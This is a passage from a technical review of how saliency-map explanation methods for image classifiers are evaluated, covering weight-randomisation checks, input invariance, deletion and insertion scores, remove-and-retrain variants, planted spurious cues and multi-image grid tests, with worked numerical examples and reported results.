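Binder and colleagues' argument about the lake and the fish was that the upper layers can't use what the lower layers don't detect. They also show that strong responses in the lower layers tend to stay important after the randomisation. They consider two equally large groups of units in the last trained layer, one with responses at least ten times as strong as the other's, below a layer with random weights. If the strong group's total contribution to a unit in the random layer is positive, the weak group's contribution will exceed it at most about 3% of the time. A map of the contributions will therefore usually be bright in the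 same places as before, even though the network can no longer classify anything.

Randomising a layer of a ResNet may not even change the output much, because skip connections copy the layer's input past the layer and add it to the result. When the researchers randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the 1,000 class scores remained clearly correlated with the old ones, and the map from layer-wise relevance propagation hardly changed. A large change in the map would have been wrong, because the network hadn't changed much. This matters most when the test randomises one layer at a time.

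Their other objection concerns noise. The part of the structural similarity index that compares patterns in maps $A$ and $B$ is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two maps within a window, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of about zero, which brings the whole expression close to zero and gives the best possible result. Since gradients in deep networks look much like noise, the gradient map's good result may owe something to its speckle.

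A contradiction between two kinds of test prompted Binder and colleagues' study. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation did worse than the gradient when the researchers randomised the weights, but clearly better when they blurred the highlighted regions and measured the fall in the network's output. The researchers conclude that a randomisation test can show whether the weights affect a map at all, but that testers shouldn't rank methods by the size of the effect.

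This is good advice, and it removes much of the support for preferring one passing method to another. The argument is a weaker defence of the methods that fail. It explains why a map should keep some of its structure, but guided backpropagation maps keep nearly all of their structure until the lower layers are randomised.

### Revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) changed the weight test in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to address some of these objections. In the first of their two versions, the tester averages the maps of several slightly altered copies of the image before making the comparison, to reduce the influence of noise. This is much the same as SmoothGrad, so this version evaluates a smoothed form of the method, which is not quite the one people use.

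The second version does away with the comparison between maps. The tester randomises the whole network at once and measures how much more complex the map becomes. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* (2025), a study of satellite and aerial images, writes the score as

$$\Psi = \frac{\xi(\Phi(x, f_R)) - \xi(\Phi(x, f))}{\xi(\Phi(x, f))}$$

Here $\Phi(x, f)$ is the map for the trained network, $\Phi(x, f_R)$ is the map for the random one, and $\xi$ measures complexity. Hedström and colleagues use entropy, which is low when most values in the map are nearly the same and high when they vary widely. If the entropy rises from 2 for the trained network to 3 for the random one, the score is 0.5.

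A method that returns noise for every network now scores about zero, and so does an edge detector, because neither one's maps become more complex when the network is randomised. Randomising every layer at once also avoids having to choose which layer to start with. According to Hedström and colleagues, both versions made the results more reliable in their experiments. But the entropy score ignores where the saliency falls, so a method would score very well if it neatly marked the wrong object for the trained network and produced noise for the random one.

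Randomisation can also start from the bottom layer, as Binder and colleagues suggest, which destroys the strong responses immediately. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) tests both directions on its method for explaining how close two items are in a network's internal representation. In both cases, the structure in its maps disappears after the first layer is randomised. For class maps, a more direct check is to keep the weights and change the class. *On the Effectiveness of Methods and Metrics for Explainable AI* includes such a test, measuring the structural similarity between the maps for two classes. Plain Excitation Backprop would do badly on this test in a deep network, because its signals for different classes converge as they pass down through the layers.

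### When the map should stay the same

The randomisation tests are based on the idea that changing the network should change the map. In *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) propose, conversely, that a change that doesn't affect the network's behaviour shouldn't affect the map. They call this requirement input invariance.

Their example adds the same image $m$ to every input and corrects for it in the first layer. If a unit there computes $w^T x + b$, its new constant term is

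$$b_2 = b - w^T m$$

The shift and the correction cancel, so every later value in the network, the predictions and the gradient all stay the same. The researchers did this to an MNIST network with 98.3% accuracy, shifting the pixel values from between 0 and 1 to between −1 and 0.

In the three-pixel network, subtracting 2 from every pixel turns $(2, 1, 1)$ into $(0, -1, -1)$. Adding constant terms of 4 and 6 to the hidden units keeps $h_1 = 4$, $h_2 = 3$ and the score at 1. The gradient also stays at $(2, 0, -3)$, but gradient times input changes from $(4, 0, -3)$ to $(0, 0, 3)$. Its peak moves from the cat to the context pixel, which turns a hit in the pointing game into a miss. The context pixel also changes from evidence against "cat" to evidence for it.

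The MNIST results followed the same pattern. When Kindermans and colleagues added the same number to every pixel, the maps from the gradient and guided backpropagation didn't change, but those from gradient times input and layer-wise relevance propagation did. Integrated gradients passed when its baseline was the darkest value in the data, which moves with the shift, and failed when the baseline was zero. It failed with both baselines when they added a checkered pattern instead, and the pattern appeared in the map. SmoothGrad passed only when the method it was smoothing passed. They also used a hand-drawn cat to choose a shift that was meant to make the cat appear in the explanation of a digit.

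The methods that fail have a reasonable defence. Zero means black in one version of the data and white in the other, so a map that compares the image with zero makes a different comparison in each version. A user who always compares with black gets the same map under a uniform shift. Kindermans and colleagues suggest normalising the data, which helps with uniform shifts but not with every kind of change. Their result shows that a map that compares the image with a reference point has no definite meaning until the user states that point.

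Passing any one test is also weak evidence that a saliency method is sound. Guided backpropagation passes this test, and an edge detector would too if the shift were uniform. The plain gradient passes both this test and the randomisation tests, yet adding the function that Srinivas and Fleuret describe can change the gradient without affecting any prediction.

Small changes to the image itself can have a similar effect. Adebayo and colleagues cite *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile*, by Ghorbani and colleagues, as another demonstration that an attacker can manipulate explanations. Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) showed, according to Kokhlikyan and colleagues, that changes too small for a person to see are enough. They trace the problem to the shape of the function the network computes. With ReLUs, a network's score consists of straight pieces that meet at sharp corners. Crossing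 a corner hardly changes the score but can drastically change its slope, and therefore the gradient map.

A gradient map that jumps in this way may still be faithful in a narrow sense, since it correctly gives the slope at each of the two images. But it is a poor explanation if it applies to one photograph and not to another that looks identical and gets the same answer. Replacing the ReLU with Softplus, a similar function with a rounded corner, makes the maps harder to manipulate. Kokhlikyan and colleagues also found that the Softplus network's maps predicted more accurately how its output would respond to small random changes in the input. However, the Softplus network computes a slightly different function, so its map is faithful to the original network only to the extent that the two networks agree.

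## Removing the highlighted pixels to see whether the prediction changes

A saliency map can depend on the network's weights and still mark the wrong pixels. A more direct test is to remove the marked pixels and run the network again. If a classifier used the water to recognise a boat, the score for "boat" should fall when someone paints over the water. Researchers use such removals to make saliency maps and to judge them, and *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) does both.

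### Maps made from random masks

RISE needs no access to the network's weights or gradients. A program blacks out random parts of the photograph, runs the network, records the probability of the class, and repeats this thousands of times. A pixel's saliency is the average probability over the masks that left it visible:

$$S(\lambda) \approx \frac{p_1 M_1(\lambda) + p_2 M_2(\lambda) + \dots + p_N M_N(\lambda)}{qN}$$

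Here $\lambda$ is a pixel, $N$ is the number of masks, and $p_i$ is the probability of the class when mask $M_i$ is applied to the image. A mask is 1 where the image stays visible and 0 where it is blacked out. Each mask leaves a given pixel visible with probability $q$, so the pixel is visible under about $qN$ masks.

Each mask starts as a 7-by-7 grid in which every cell has an even chance of being visible. The program enlarges the grid smoothly to the size of the photograph and shifts it by a random amount. Masking every pixel independently would require far more samples, and the resulting speckle could itself distort the classifier's output. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks per photograph for VGG-16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, so a RISE map requires thousands of runs of the classifier, while Grad-CAM requires one backward pass.

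### Searching for the best mask

Another way to build a map from removals is to search for one good mask. Ruth Fong and Andrea Vedaldi proposed this in 2017, and Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, later summarised the objective as

$$m_{\lambda,\beta} = \arg\max_m\ \Phi(m \otimes x) - \lambda\lVert m\rVert_1 - \beta\,\mathcal{S}(m)$$

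The operation $m \otimes x$ keeps the parts of the image $x$ where the mask $m$ is 1 and blurs the rest. The method searches for a mask that keeps the class score $\Phi$ high, covers little of the image (the second term) and has a smooth shape (the third). Different values of $\lambda$ and $\beta$ give different masks, and because the three terms have no common unit, the formula provides no basis for choosing among them.

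The later version, from 2019, fixes the area instead. It considers only smooth masks that keep a chosen share of the image, such as 10%, and finds the one with the highest class score. Repeating the search for several areas gives the smallest region that scores at least as high as the whole photograph. For one picture of a porcupine, about 15% of the image was enough. When Fong and colleagues blurred the highest-scoring 20% and kept everything else, the score fell to about that of a completely blurred picture.

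Without the smoothness requirement, the search tends to find odd patterns that exploit weaknesses of the network, much like the imperceptible changes that make a classifier label a panda as a fur hat. In *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, Phang, Park and Geras (2020) compared masks fitted to one fixed classifier with masks fitted to a changing pool of classifiers, which are harder to exploit. In one pair of otherwise similar set-ups, using the pool lowered the localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4%. But they point out that a mask fitted to the pool shows what any classifier could use, so it may be a poor explanation of a particular one.

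### Deletion and insertion

Tests based on annotated boxes penalise a map for marking context that the classifier used. To avoid this, Petsiuk and colleagues propose two scores that need no annotation.

For the deletion score, a program sets the most salient pixels to zero, a few at a time, and records the class probability after each step until the image is blank. It then plots the probability against the fraction of pixels removed and takes the area under the curve. This area is the average probability, so a low value means the probability fell early. Insertion starts from a blurred copy of the photograph and restores the most salient pixels first. Here a high area is better because it means a few pixels were enough to recover the prediction.

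The insertion test restores pixels to a blurred image because, on a plain background, a restored patch that happens to be oval might look like a balloon to the classifier. Blurring makes this less likely. The deletion test replaces pixels with a plain filling because blurring a small patch has little effect when a good classifier can guess what was there from the surroundings.

On ImageNet with ResNet-50, RISE scored 0.108 on deletion and 0.727 on insertion, compared with 0.123 and 0.677 for Grad-CAM. RISE probably has an advantage here because it selects pixels by blacking out parts of the image and measuring the probability, which is nearly what the deletion test does.

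An older score, average drop, multiplies the photograph by the map, scaled to run from 0 to 1, and measures the percentage by which the class probability falls. A small drop counts as good, but a map close to 1 nearly everywhere also scores very well because it leaves the photograph almost unchanged. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues do not report average drop, citing a flaw that the paper on Opti-CAM, another method, identified in 2024.

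Average drop can also contradict the other two scores. When Schinagl and colleagues compared several methods on a vision transformer, MDA beat ViT-CX on both deletion (0.156 against 0.175) and insertion (0.611 against 0.571) but had a worse average drop (48.7% against 12.5%).

### What removal measures in the three-pixel network

The three-pixel network has a "cat" score of 1 for the input $(2, 1, 1)$. Setting pixels to zero changes the score as follows:

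| Pixels set to zero | Score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +3 |
| 1 and 2 | −2 | −3 |

Removing any one pixel lowers the score by exactly that pixel's value in the gradient-times-input map, $(4, 0, -3)$. The gradient, $(2, 0, -3)$, measures how quickly the score changes as a pixel becomes slightly brighter. Removing pixel 1 takes away two units of brightness, so the score falls by 4, twice the pixel's gradient. If the gradient map shows only absolute values, pixel 3 is highlighted most, but removing it raises the cat score.

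The deletion test penalises this. Removing the pixels in the order given by gradient times input changes the score from 1 to −3, −2 and then 0, and the area under the curve is −1.5. (The area can be negative because the example uses scores instead of probabilities.) Removing them in the order given by the unsigned gradient changes the score from 1 to 4, 0 and 0, and the area is 1.5.

Even gradient times input fails when two pixels are removed together. It predicts a fall of 4 for pixels 1 and 2, but the score falls by only 3, because the ReLU stops the first hidden unit at zero. RISE accounts for such combinations by averaging over many masks. Over all eight possible masks of this input, its map is $(2.5, 0.5, -0.75)$. A pixel with no effect would get 0.625, the average score over all masks, rather than zero. Pixel 2 therefore slightly lowers the "cat" score on average, even though its value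 of 0.5 is positive.

RISE, gradient times input and Excitation Backprop all rank the three pixels in the same order, so they get the same deletion score. Excitation Backprop gives pixel 3 a value of zero, so its map doesn't show that the pixel counts against "cat". The deletion test can't detect this because it uses only the order.

### Images unlike any the network has seen

Zero is an ordinary pixel value in the small network. But a photograph with thousands of blacked-out pixels is unlike anything in a real network's training data, so the prediction may change because the image is strange, not because the missing pixels mattered.

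Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a trained ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. But a new ResNet-50 trained on similarly damaged photographs reached 63.53%, so most of the information about the class was still there, and the original network couldn't use it.

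Hooker and colleagues' test, remove and retrain (ROAR), computes a saliency map for every training and test image, replaces the most salient 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels with the average colour, and trains a new network from scratch on the modified images. A larger drop in accuracy indicates a better map. They tested 18 variants of saliency methods on ImageNet and on collections of bird and food photographs, training five networks for each setting.

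The first test of the idea used artificial data with 16 input values, only four of which carried information. The worst possible ranking by importance puts those four last. When values were removed in that order without retraining the model, accuracy dropped quickly, which made the ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the values were gone and the informative ones began to disappear.

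These are the accuracies on ImageNet after removing the top 90% of pixels:

| Ranking of the pixels | Accuracy after retraining (%) |
|---|---|
| Random | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 68.20 |
| Guided backpropagation | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared, from gradients | 11.09 |
| VarGrad, from gradients | 10.41 |

Removing random pixels did more damage than removing those marked by any of the three basic methods. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of these gradients, while VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients themselves.

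Hooker and colleagues got the poor result for the basic methods when they ranked pixels by signed values, so a pixel with a steep negative slope counted as one of the least important. When they squared the values first, which gives the same order as ignoring the signs, the basic methods did slightly better than random, which is still a weak result. The squared result is more relevant to the usual gradient map, which also ignores signs.

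Retraining also changes what the test measures. Suppose a map correctly marks the copyright tag that the Fisher vector classifier used to recognise horses. Removing the tag and retraining can produce a classifier that recognises the horse itself, so accuracy hardly falls and the faithful map gets a poor score. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained network differs from the original and that accuracy may not fall until all copies of the same information are gone. ROAR is therefore better at showing which pixels carry information about the class than which ones a particular network used.

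### What the holes give away

*Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) raises another problem. The retrained network can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. Suppose the task is to tell whether an object is on the left or the right. A good map marks the object, the program cuts it out, and the new network can work out the answer from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good map gets a bad score.

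Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that this happens on real images. They trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, but showed it only black-and-white patterns of the pixels a map had marked. The network reached almost 80% accuracy with patterns from one method, a smoothed version of integrated gradients, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full photographs.

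Rong and colleagues make the removed pixels hard to detect by replacing each one with a weighted average of its eight neighbours. The four direct neighbours each have a weight of 1/6, and the four diagonal ones 1/12. Where neighbouring pixels are also missing, the program solves the equations for all of them together. It then adds a little noise. The resulting test, called ROAD (remove and debias), needs no retraining.

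Retraining was left out because, with the new filling, it had less effect on the rankings and took much longer. The rankings of eight saliency methods with and without retraining had a rank correlation of 0.84, up from 0.15 with a fixed colour. Evaluating one method took 33 seconds without retraining and about 65 minutes with it. The new filling also brought the results of two removal orders closer together. A tester can remove the most salient pixels first and look for a large fall in accuracy, or remove the least salient first and look for a small one. With a fixed colour, the two orders produced unrelated rankings, with a correlation of −0.01 after retraining. With the new filling, the correlation was 0.61. All eight methods were variants of integrated gradients or guided backpropagation, so the figures might differ for a wider selection.

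The results of both tests depend partly on the shape of the removed region. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, Song, Cha and Seo (2023) removed a random half of each image in a set of photographs of 200 bird species, without using any information about a network, and then retrained. Accuracy was 70.99% when the missing pixels were scattered and 28.15% when they formed one rectangle. Scattered holes leave enough pixels around them to show what was there, but a rectangle can remove the whole bird.

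A saliency method can therefore score better by producing blurry maps, which lead to the removal of connected regions. Song and colleagues blurred existing maps without using the image or the network. This blurring can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised this suspicion and reported that smoothing its own method's maps brought their ROAR results up to the level of Grad-CAM's.

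Song and colleagues also give a small example in which a map that contains no information about the network gets the better score. An image has two pixels, and the label depends only on the first. One map marks whichever pixel the network relies on, and another always marks the first pixel. The second map scores better because removing the pixel it marks always removes the information that determines the label.

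Although blurring can't add information to a speckled map, it can make the existing information easier to use, just as averaging does for noisy measurements. A better score after blurring may therefore partly reflect a better ranking of regions, but the result for random rectangles shows that the score can improve without one.

### How far the ranking depends on the tester's choices

In September 2026, *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* compared ways of removing patches from breast MRI scans. The classifier was a vision transformer that sorted scans into no lesion, benign and malignant. The researchers filled patches with black, white or the darkest value in the scan, and also tried attention masking, which makes the transformer ignore a patch. The table gives deletion scores, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout combines attention weights across layers, using the gradient of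 the class score.

| Map | Black | Darkest value | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

With black patches, a random map did about as well as the real ones and slightly better than HiResCAM. The "black" value lay outside the range of any real scan, so removing almost any patch probably disrupted the classification. With attention masking, all three methods clearly beat the random map. The researchers conclude that rankings depend strongly on the filling. But Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led in every column, with overlapping confidence intervals, so for these methods the filling had more effect on whether they could be told apart from a random map than on which one scored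 best.

The choice of class also mattered. When the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three classes, its deletion score with attention masking worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, which means that much of its lead came from using a map specific to one class. They also list two other choices that can affect the result, patch size and whether the tester follows the predicted or the true class, but they didn't vary either. Song and colleagues' rectangles suggest that patch size can have a large effect.

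Schinagl and colleagues compared the methods' scores for the predicted class with their scores for the true class on 50,000 ImageNet photographs. The ten methods ranked in the same order on deletion for both classes, and only two neighbouring methods swapped places on insertion. The two classes are the same whenever the classifier is right, which partly explains the agreement. Grad-CAM came last on both scores, although it had been among the best on the breast scans. A ranking from one network and dataset may therefore be of little use for another.

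The scores also give conflicting results. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) tested networks that label every pixel and found that insertion ranked methods differently from deletion and favoured broader maps. *On the Evaluation Consistency of Attribution-based Explanations* (2024) combines rankings from many settings to address such conflicts. This makes a conclusion less dependent on any one setting but can't correct an error that all the settings share.

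A ranking can vary from image to image too. Fresz, Loercher and Huber (2024), in *Classification Metrics for Image Explanations*, measured this by ranking the saliency methods separately on each image and calculating how well the rankings agreed. Their statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for random rankings. They applied it to scores that measure whether the map for a mosaic of four photographs falls on the photographs of the right class. For one such score on ImageNet, agreement was 0.71 with ResNet-50, while with the smaller VGG-11 it did not exceed 0.6 on any of their datasets. Different scores usually produced different rankings.

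Fresz and colleagues didn't test deletion or insertion, so we can't assume their figures hold for those scores. They took their approach from a 2020 study by Tomsett and others, which did examine removal tests without retraining. According to Rong and colleagues, that study found an "alarmingly low agreement" between such tests. An average over thousands of images can still show which method is better overall, but it is a weak reason to trust that method's map of a single photograph.

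### Training a method on the test

Schinagl and colleagues train their map-making network on the deletion and insertion scores themselves. Its training loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_{\text{del}}\cdot \text{deletion area} - \lambda_{\text{ins}}\cdot \text{insertion area}$$

with both weights set to 1. An ordinary sort would make training impossible, because a slight change in the map usually leaves the order of the pixels as it was and then suddenly swaps two of them, which gives no useful slope. The researchers therefore use a soft sort, in which a region can be partly inside the group to be removed.

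On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, the trained network had a slightly better deletion score than the best existing method (0.138 against 0.142) but a worse insertion score (0.611 against 0.638). After three further training steps on each test photograph, it had the best score on both, with 0.122 for deletion and 0.649 for insertion.

Training a network directly to mark the pixels whose removal changes the prediction most is reasonable if that is all faithfulness means. But the network can also learn which holes confuse the classifier, whether or not the classifier normally uses the pixels that were removed. To reduce this risk, Schinagl and colleagues remove regions instead of single pixels during training, vary the size and position of the regions, and penalise isolated bright spots. They also describe the scores as proxies that depend on what replaces the removed pixels.

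These precautions make the maps more credible, but a good deletion score is still weaker evidence for this method than for Grad-CAM, because this method was trained to lower that score and Grad-CAM was not. The researchers report that their method also does well on ROAD and on a test that compares maps with object outlines. ROAD is only partly independent of the training, because it also removes the highest-ranked pixels and measures how the same classifier responds, and the comparison with outlines measures plausibility.

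## Planting a known cue to see whether the map finds it

Removal tests have no correct map to compare with, because nobody knows beforehand which pixels the network relied on. Testers can instead arrange the evidence in advance by adding a cue to the training images of one class, or by building the network so that only part of an image can affect a score. They then check whether the saliency map marks the right part. The copyright tag on the horse pictures was an accidental case of the same kind.

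### A hospital tag, stripes and a blurred background

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes an engineer who receives a network trained to detect arthritis in knee X-rays. The engineer doesn't know that the network relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the image. The researchers wanted to know whether saliency maps would reveal this reliance.

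The researchers used hand X-rays sorted into five stages of development, knee X-rays sorted into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added each cue (a small tag, a pair of vertical stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of only one class, such as children before puberty, and trained a network on the result.

The researchers could confirm that a network relied on the cue without using a map. They took images without the cue that the network had assigned to other classes, added the cue, and counted how often the answer switched to the cue's class. A network that switched more than 85% of the time counted as relying on the cue. A normal network had to stay below 10% for every cue and class.

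They then compared pairs of maps using structural similarity, the measure from the randomisation tests. Three of their comparisons matter most here:

- **Known cue:** the map from the cue-reliant network, for an image with the cue, against an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- **False alarm:** the map from a normal network, for an image with the cue, against the same ideal map. A high value is bad, because this network ignores the cue.
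- **Unknown cue:** the maps from the two networks for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because someone who inspects ordinary images would see nothing unusual.

These are the results for the hand X-rays. The researchers treat similarity values of 0.2 to 0.4 as weak, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high.

| Method | Known cue, tag | False alarm, tag | Unknown cue, tag | Known cue, blur |
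|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.39 | 0.20 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.13 |

All four methods marked the tag when the network relied on it, but they also marked it to a fair extent when the network didn't. On the dog photographs, the gradient map was closer to the ideal map for the network that ignored the tag (0.76) than for the one that relied on it (0.71). A bright tag in a saliency map is therefore poor evidence that the network uses the tag. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag, but it tends to redraw whatever is in the image, including sharp edges like the tag's.

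Any map with large dark areas may score well, whichever network it comes from, because the ideal map is dark almost everywhere. The ideal map is also correct only if the cue-reliant network uses nothing except the tag. If the network also uses the bones, a faithful map loses points for showing this.

The unknown-cue scores are the hardest to interpret. Three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, so their maps did differ between the two networks. But gradient maps might differ just as much between two normal networks trained from different random weights, and Adebayo and colleagues don't report that comparison. They conclude that the maps don't reveal an unknown cue. The stronger reason to believe this is that a map of an image without a tag has no tag to mark, and the engineer has no normal network to compare with. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) also compares explanations from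 networks with and without a planted cue, but concludes more mildly that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown cues.

Adebayo and colleagues advise anyone who suspects that a classifier relies on a visible cue to make maps for images that contain the cue, using the class that the cue would favour.

### With and without a warning

The same researchers asked 200 people to judge dog-breed classifiers. About half had trained a machine-learning model before. Participants rated how likely they were to recommend each classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned a randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues.

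For classifiers that relied on a cue, the median rating was 4 when participants saw only the predictions and 3 when they also saw SmoothGrad maps. The warning didn't change either median. For normal classifiers, the median with SmoothGrad maps was 4 in both groups. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious about the defective classifiers. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and an engineer who gave that rating might still deploy the network.

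The only median below 3 was a 2 for a defective classifier, from participants who had the warning and saw results from TCAV. TCAV, which isn't a saliency method, measures how strongly a class score responds to a concept that the user names, such as "tag", so someone has to think of the tag before testing for it.

### Cues without a sharp outline

The maps did much worse with the blurred background. Their similarity to the ideal map was at most 0.21 on the hand X-rays and 0.35 on the other two collections, even though the networks relied on the blur enough to pass the 85% threshold. The size of the drop is uncertain, because an appendix table gives much higher values for what appears to be the same comparison, including 0.70 for the gradient, under a name the paper never defines. But Adebayo and colleagues report that a separate 2021 study by Zhou and others also found saliency methods ineffective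 for cues that are hard to see.

Blur is hard to show on a map because a map can mark the background but can't show that it matters because it is blurred. A viewer who sees the background highlighted would probably look for an object there. Some natural cues have the same problem. Adebayo and colleagues cite a network for detecting hip fractures that relied on which scanner had taken the X-ray, and a scanner can affect the whole image. The detector of AI-generated photographs from the section on the pointing game may also rely on a pattern across the whole image.

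Planted cues also tend to be stronger than natural ones. The tag determined most of the network's answers, whereas most of the training pictures of hummingbirds don't clearly show a feeder. A method that finds a dominant, sharply outlined cue could still miss one that only occasionally changes the answer.

### One photograph per class

Moritz Böhle, Mario Fritz and Bernt Schiele used a grid of photographs to avoid planting anything. The tester joins several photographs of different classes into one image, runs the network on it, and makes a map for one of the classes. The score for that class's tile $x_i$ is the share of the map's positive values that fall on it:

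$$L_i = \frac{\sum_{p \in x_i} A^+(p)}{\sum_{j}\sum_{p \in x_j} A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive value at pixel $p$. In a grid of 2 by 2 photographs, a uniform map scores 25%. Unlike the pointing game, this test doesn't penalise a map for marking context within the photograph. Marking the water under a boat counts as correct, just as marking the boat does, because both are in the same tile.

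The test's weak point is its assumption that the other tiles hold no evidence for the class. *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) shows a grid with two dogs of different breeds. The network classifies each photograph correctly when it is shown alone, but in the grid the score for one breed also responds to the other dog. A map that marks both dogs may therefore be faithful but still lose points.

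Their remedy, DiFull, modifies the network to run the convolutional layers on each tile separately and give each tile its own final classifier, which receives nothing from the other tiles. Any nonzero value outside the correct tile is then certainly an error. To make the test harder, the researchers put the same class in the top left and bottom right tiles, so a method that marks anything resembling the class will mark both.

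They made 2,000 maps per method for each version of the test, using VGG11 and an 18-layer ResNet. On the ordinary grid, pixel-level gradient-based maps did little better than chance. On the disconnected grid, the same methods and guided backpropagation were almost perfect. That success isn't very informative, because no signal can travel back from the score to a disconnected tile.

Grad-CAM did well on the ordinary grid when the researchers read it at the last layer, but worse on the disconnected one, where it marked both copies of the class. A small example shows why. Suppose each tile is one cell, and a feature map for "dog" responds equally to the two dogs. The score for the top left tile depends only on that tile, so the slope is 1 there and 0 elsewhere:

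$$A = \begin{pmatrix}3&0\\0&3\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \frac{\partial S}{\partial A} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Grad-CAM averages the slopes to 0.25 and multiplies the whole feature map by that average, which gives both dogs a value of 0.75 and a score of 50%. Multiplying each cell by its own slope instead gives the dogs values of 3 and 0, and a score of 100%. LayerCAM keeps the slopes separate and didn't have this problem in the experiment. Draelos and Carin found the same fault in Grad-CAM. It matters less for an ordinary network that ends in global average pooling.

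RISE did poorly on every version. A pixel outside the right tile gets credit whenever a random mask leaves it visible along with pixels inside the tile, and this error averages out only over many masks. Rao and colleagues used 1,000 masks per image, far fewer than the original RISE paper used, so more masks might have improved the score.

Much of the difference between methods came from the layer at which the maps were computed. At the last layer, integrated gradients and gradient times input located the right tile about as well as Grad-CAM. When the researchers smoothed pixel-level integrated gradients with a window of 257 pixels, on images 448 pixels wide, the maps for VGG11 located the tile better than Grad-CAM's. Smoothing also raised the rank correlation between the two methods' scores from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning they tended to succeed and fail on the same grids. The right tile always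 fills a quarter of the image, which suits a window this wide, so the gain may not carry over to smaller pieces of evidence. Rao and colleagues point out that neither version of the test can show which parts of the right tile a map should mark.

### Retraining only the last layer

A method's score on the grid depends surprisingly strongly on how someone trained the network's last layer. Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, took networks pretrained in several ways, froze all their weights, and trained only a new final layer for the ImageNet classes. They did this once with the usual softmax loss and once with binary cross-entropy, which treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question:

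$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_c \Big[t_c \log \sigma(S_c) + (1 - t_c)\log\big(1 - \sigma(S_c)\big)\Big]$$

Here $t_c$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and $\sigma$ turns each score into a probability independently of the other scores.

With layer-wise relevance propagation, the share of the map on the right tile rose from 52% to 92% for one network, and from 50% to 80%, 48% to 66% and 19% to 51% for three others. The maps also improved for vision transformers, whose accuracy stayed similar. One transformer classified 77.2% of images correctly with softmax and 77.6% with binary cross-entropy, and a saliency method made for transformers gained 11.7 points on the grid. Grad-CAM and gradient times input didn't improve consistently on standard networks.

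The researchers suspect that the cause is the shift Srinivas and Fleuret described, which changes all the class scores equally and has no effect on softmax training. Adding the same vector to the last-layer weights of every class produces such a shift, and a saliency method that uses the weights will spread it over the map. Binary cross-entropy penalises the shift, because raising every score also makes the wrong classes more probable. To demonstrate the shift's effect on the maps, Gairola and colleagues constructed two last layers that give identical predictions for every image but whose maps scored 65.7% and 11.9%.

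This is the best evidence so far that the shift matters in ordinary training and not only when someone tampers with a network. It isn't conclusive, because the two trained layers compute different functions. The layer trained with binary cross-entropy may rely more on features specific to one class, in which case its maps improved because the classifier changed. The constructed pair doesn't have this ambiguity, but it wasn't produced by training.

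A grid score describes a saliency method together with a particular network. The score also depends on the design of the network's last layer. In one network, replacing that single layer with three layers of a type called B-cos raised the grid score of integrated gradients from 70% to 89% and the network's accuracy from 70.6% to 73.1%. Using three ordinary layers instead lowered the grid score on ImageNet.

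### Birds with removable parts

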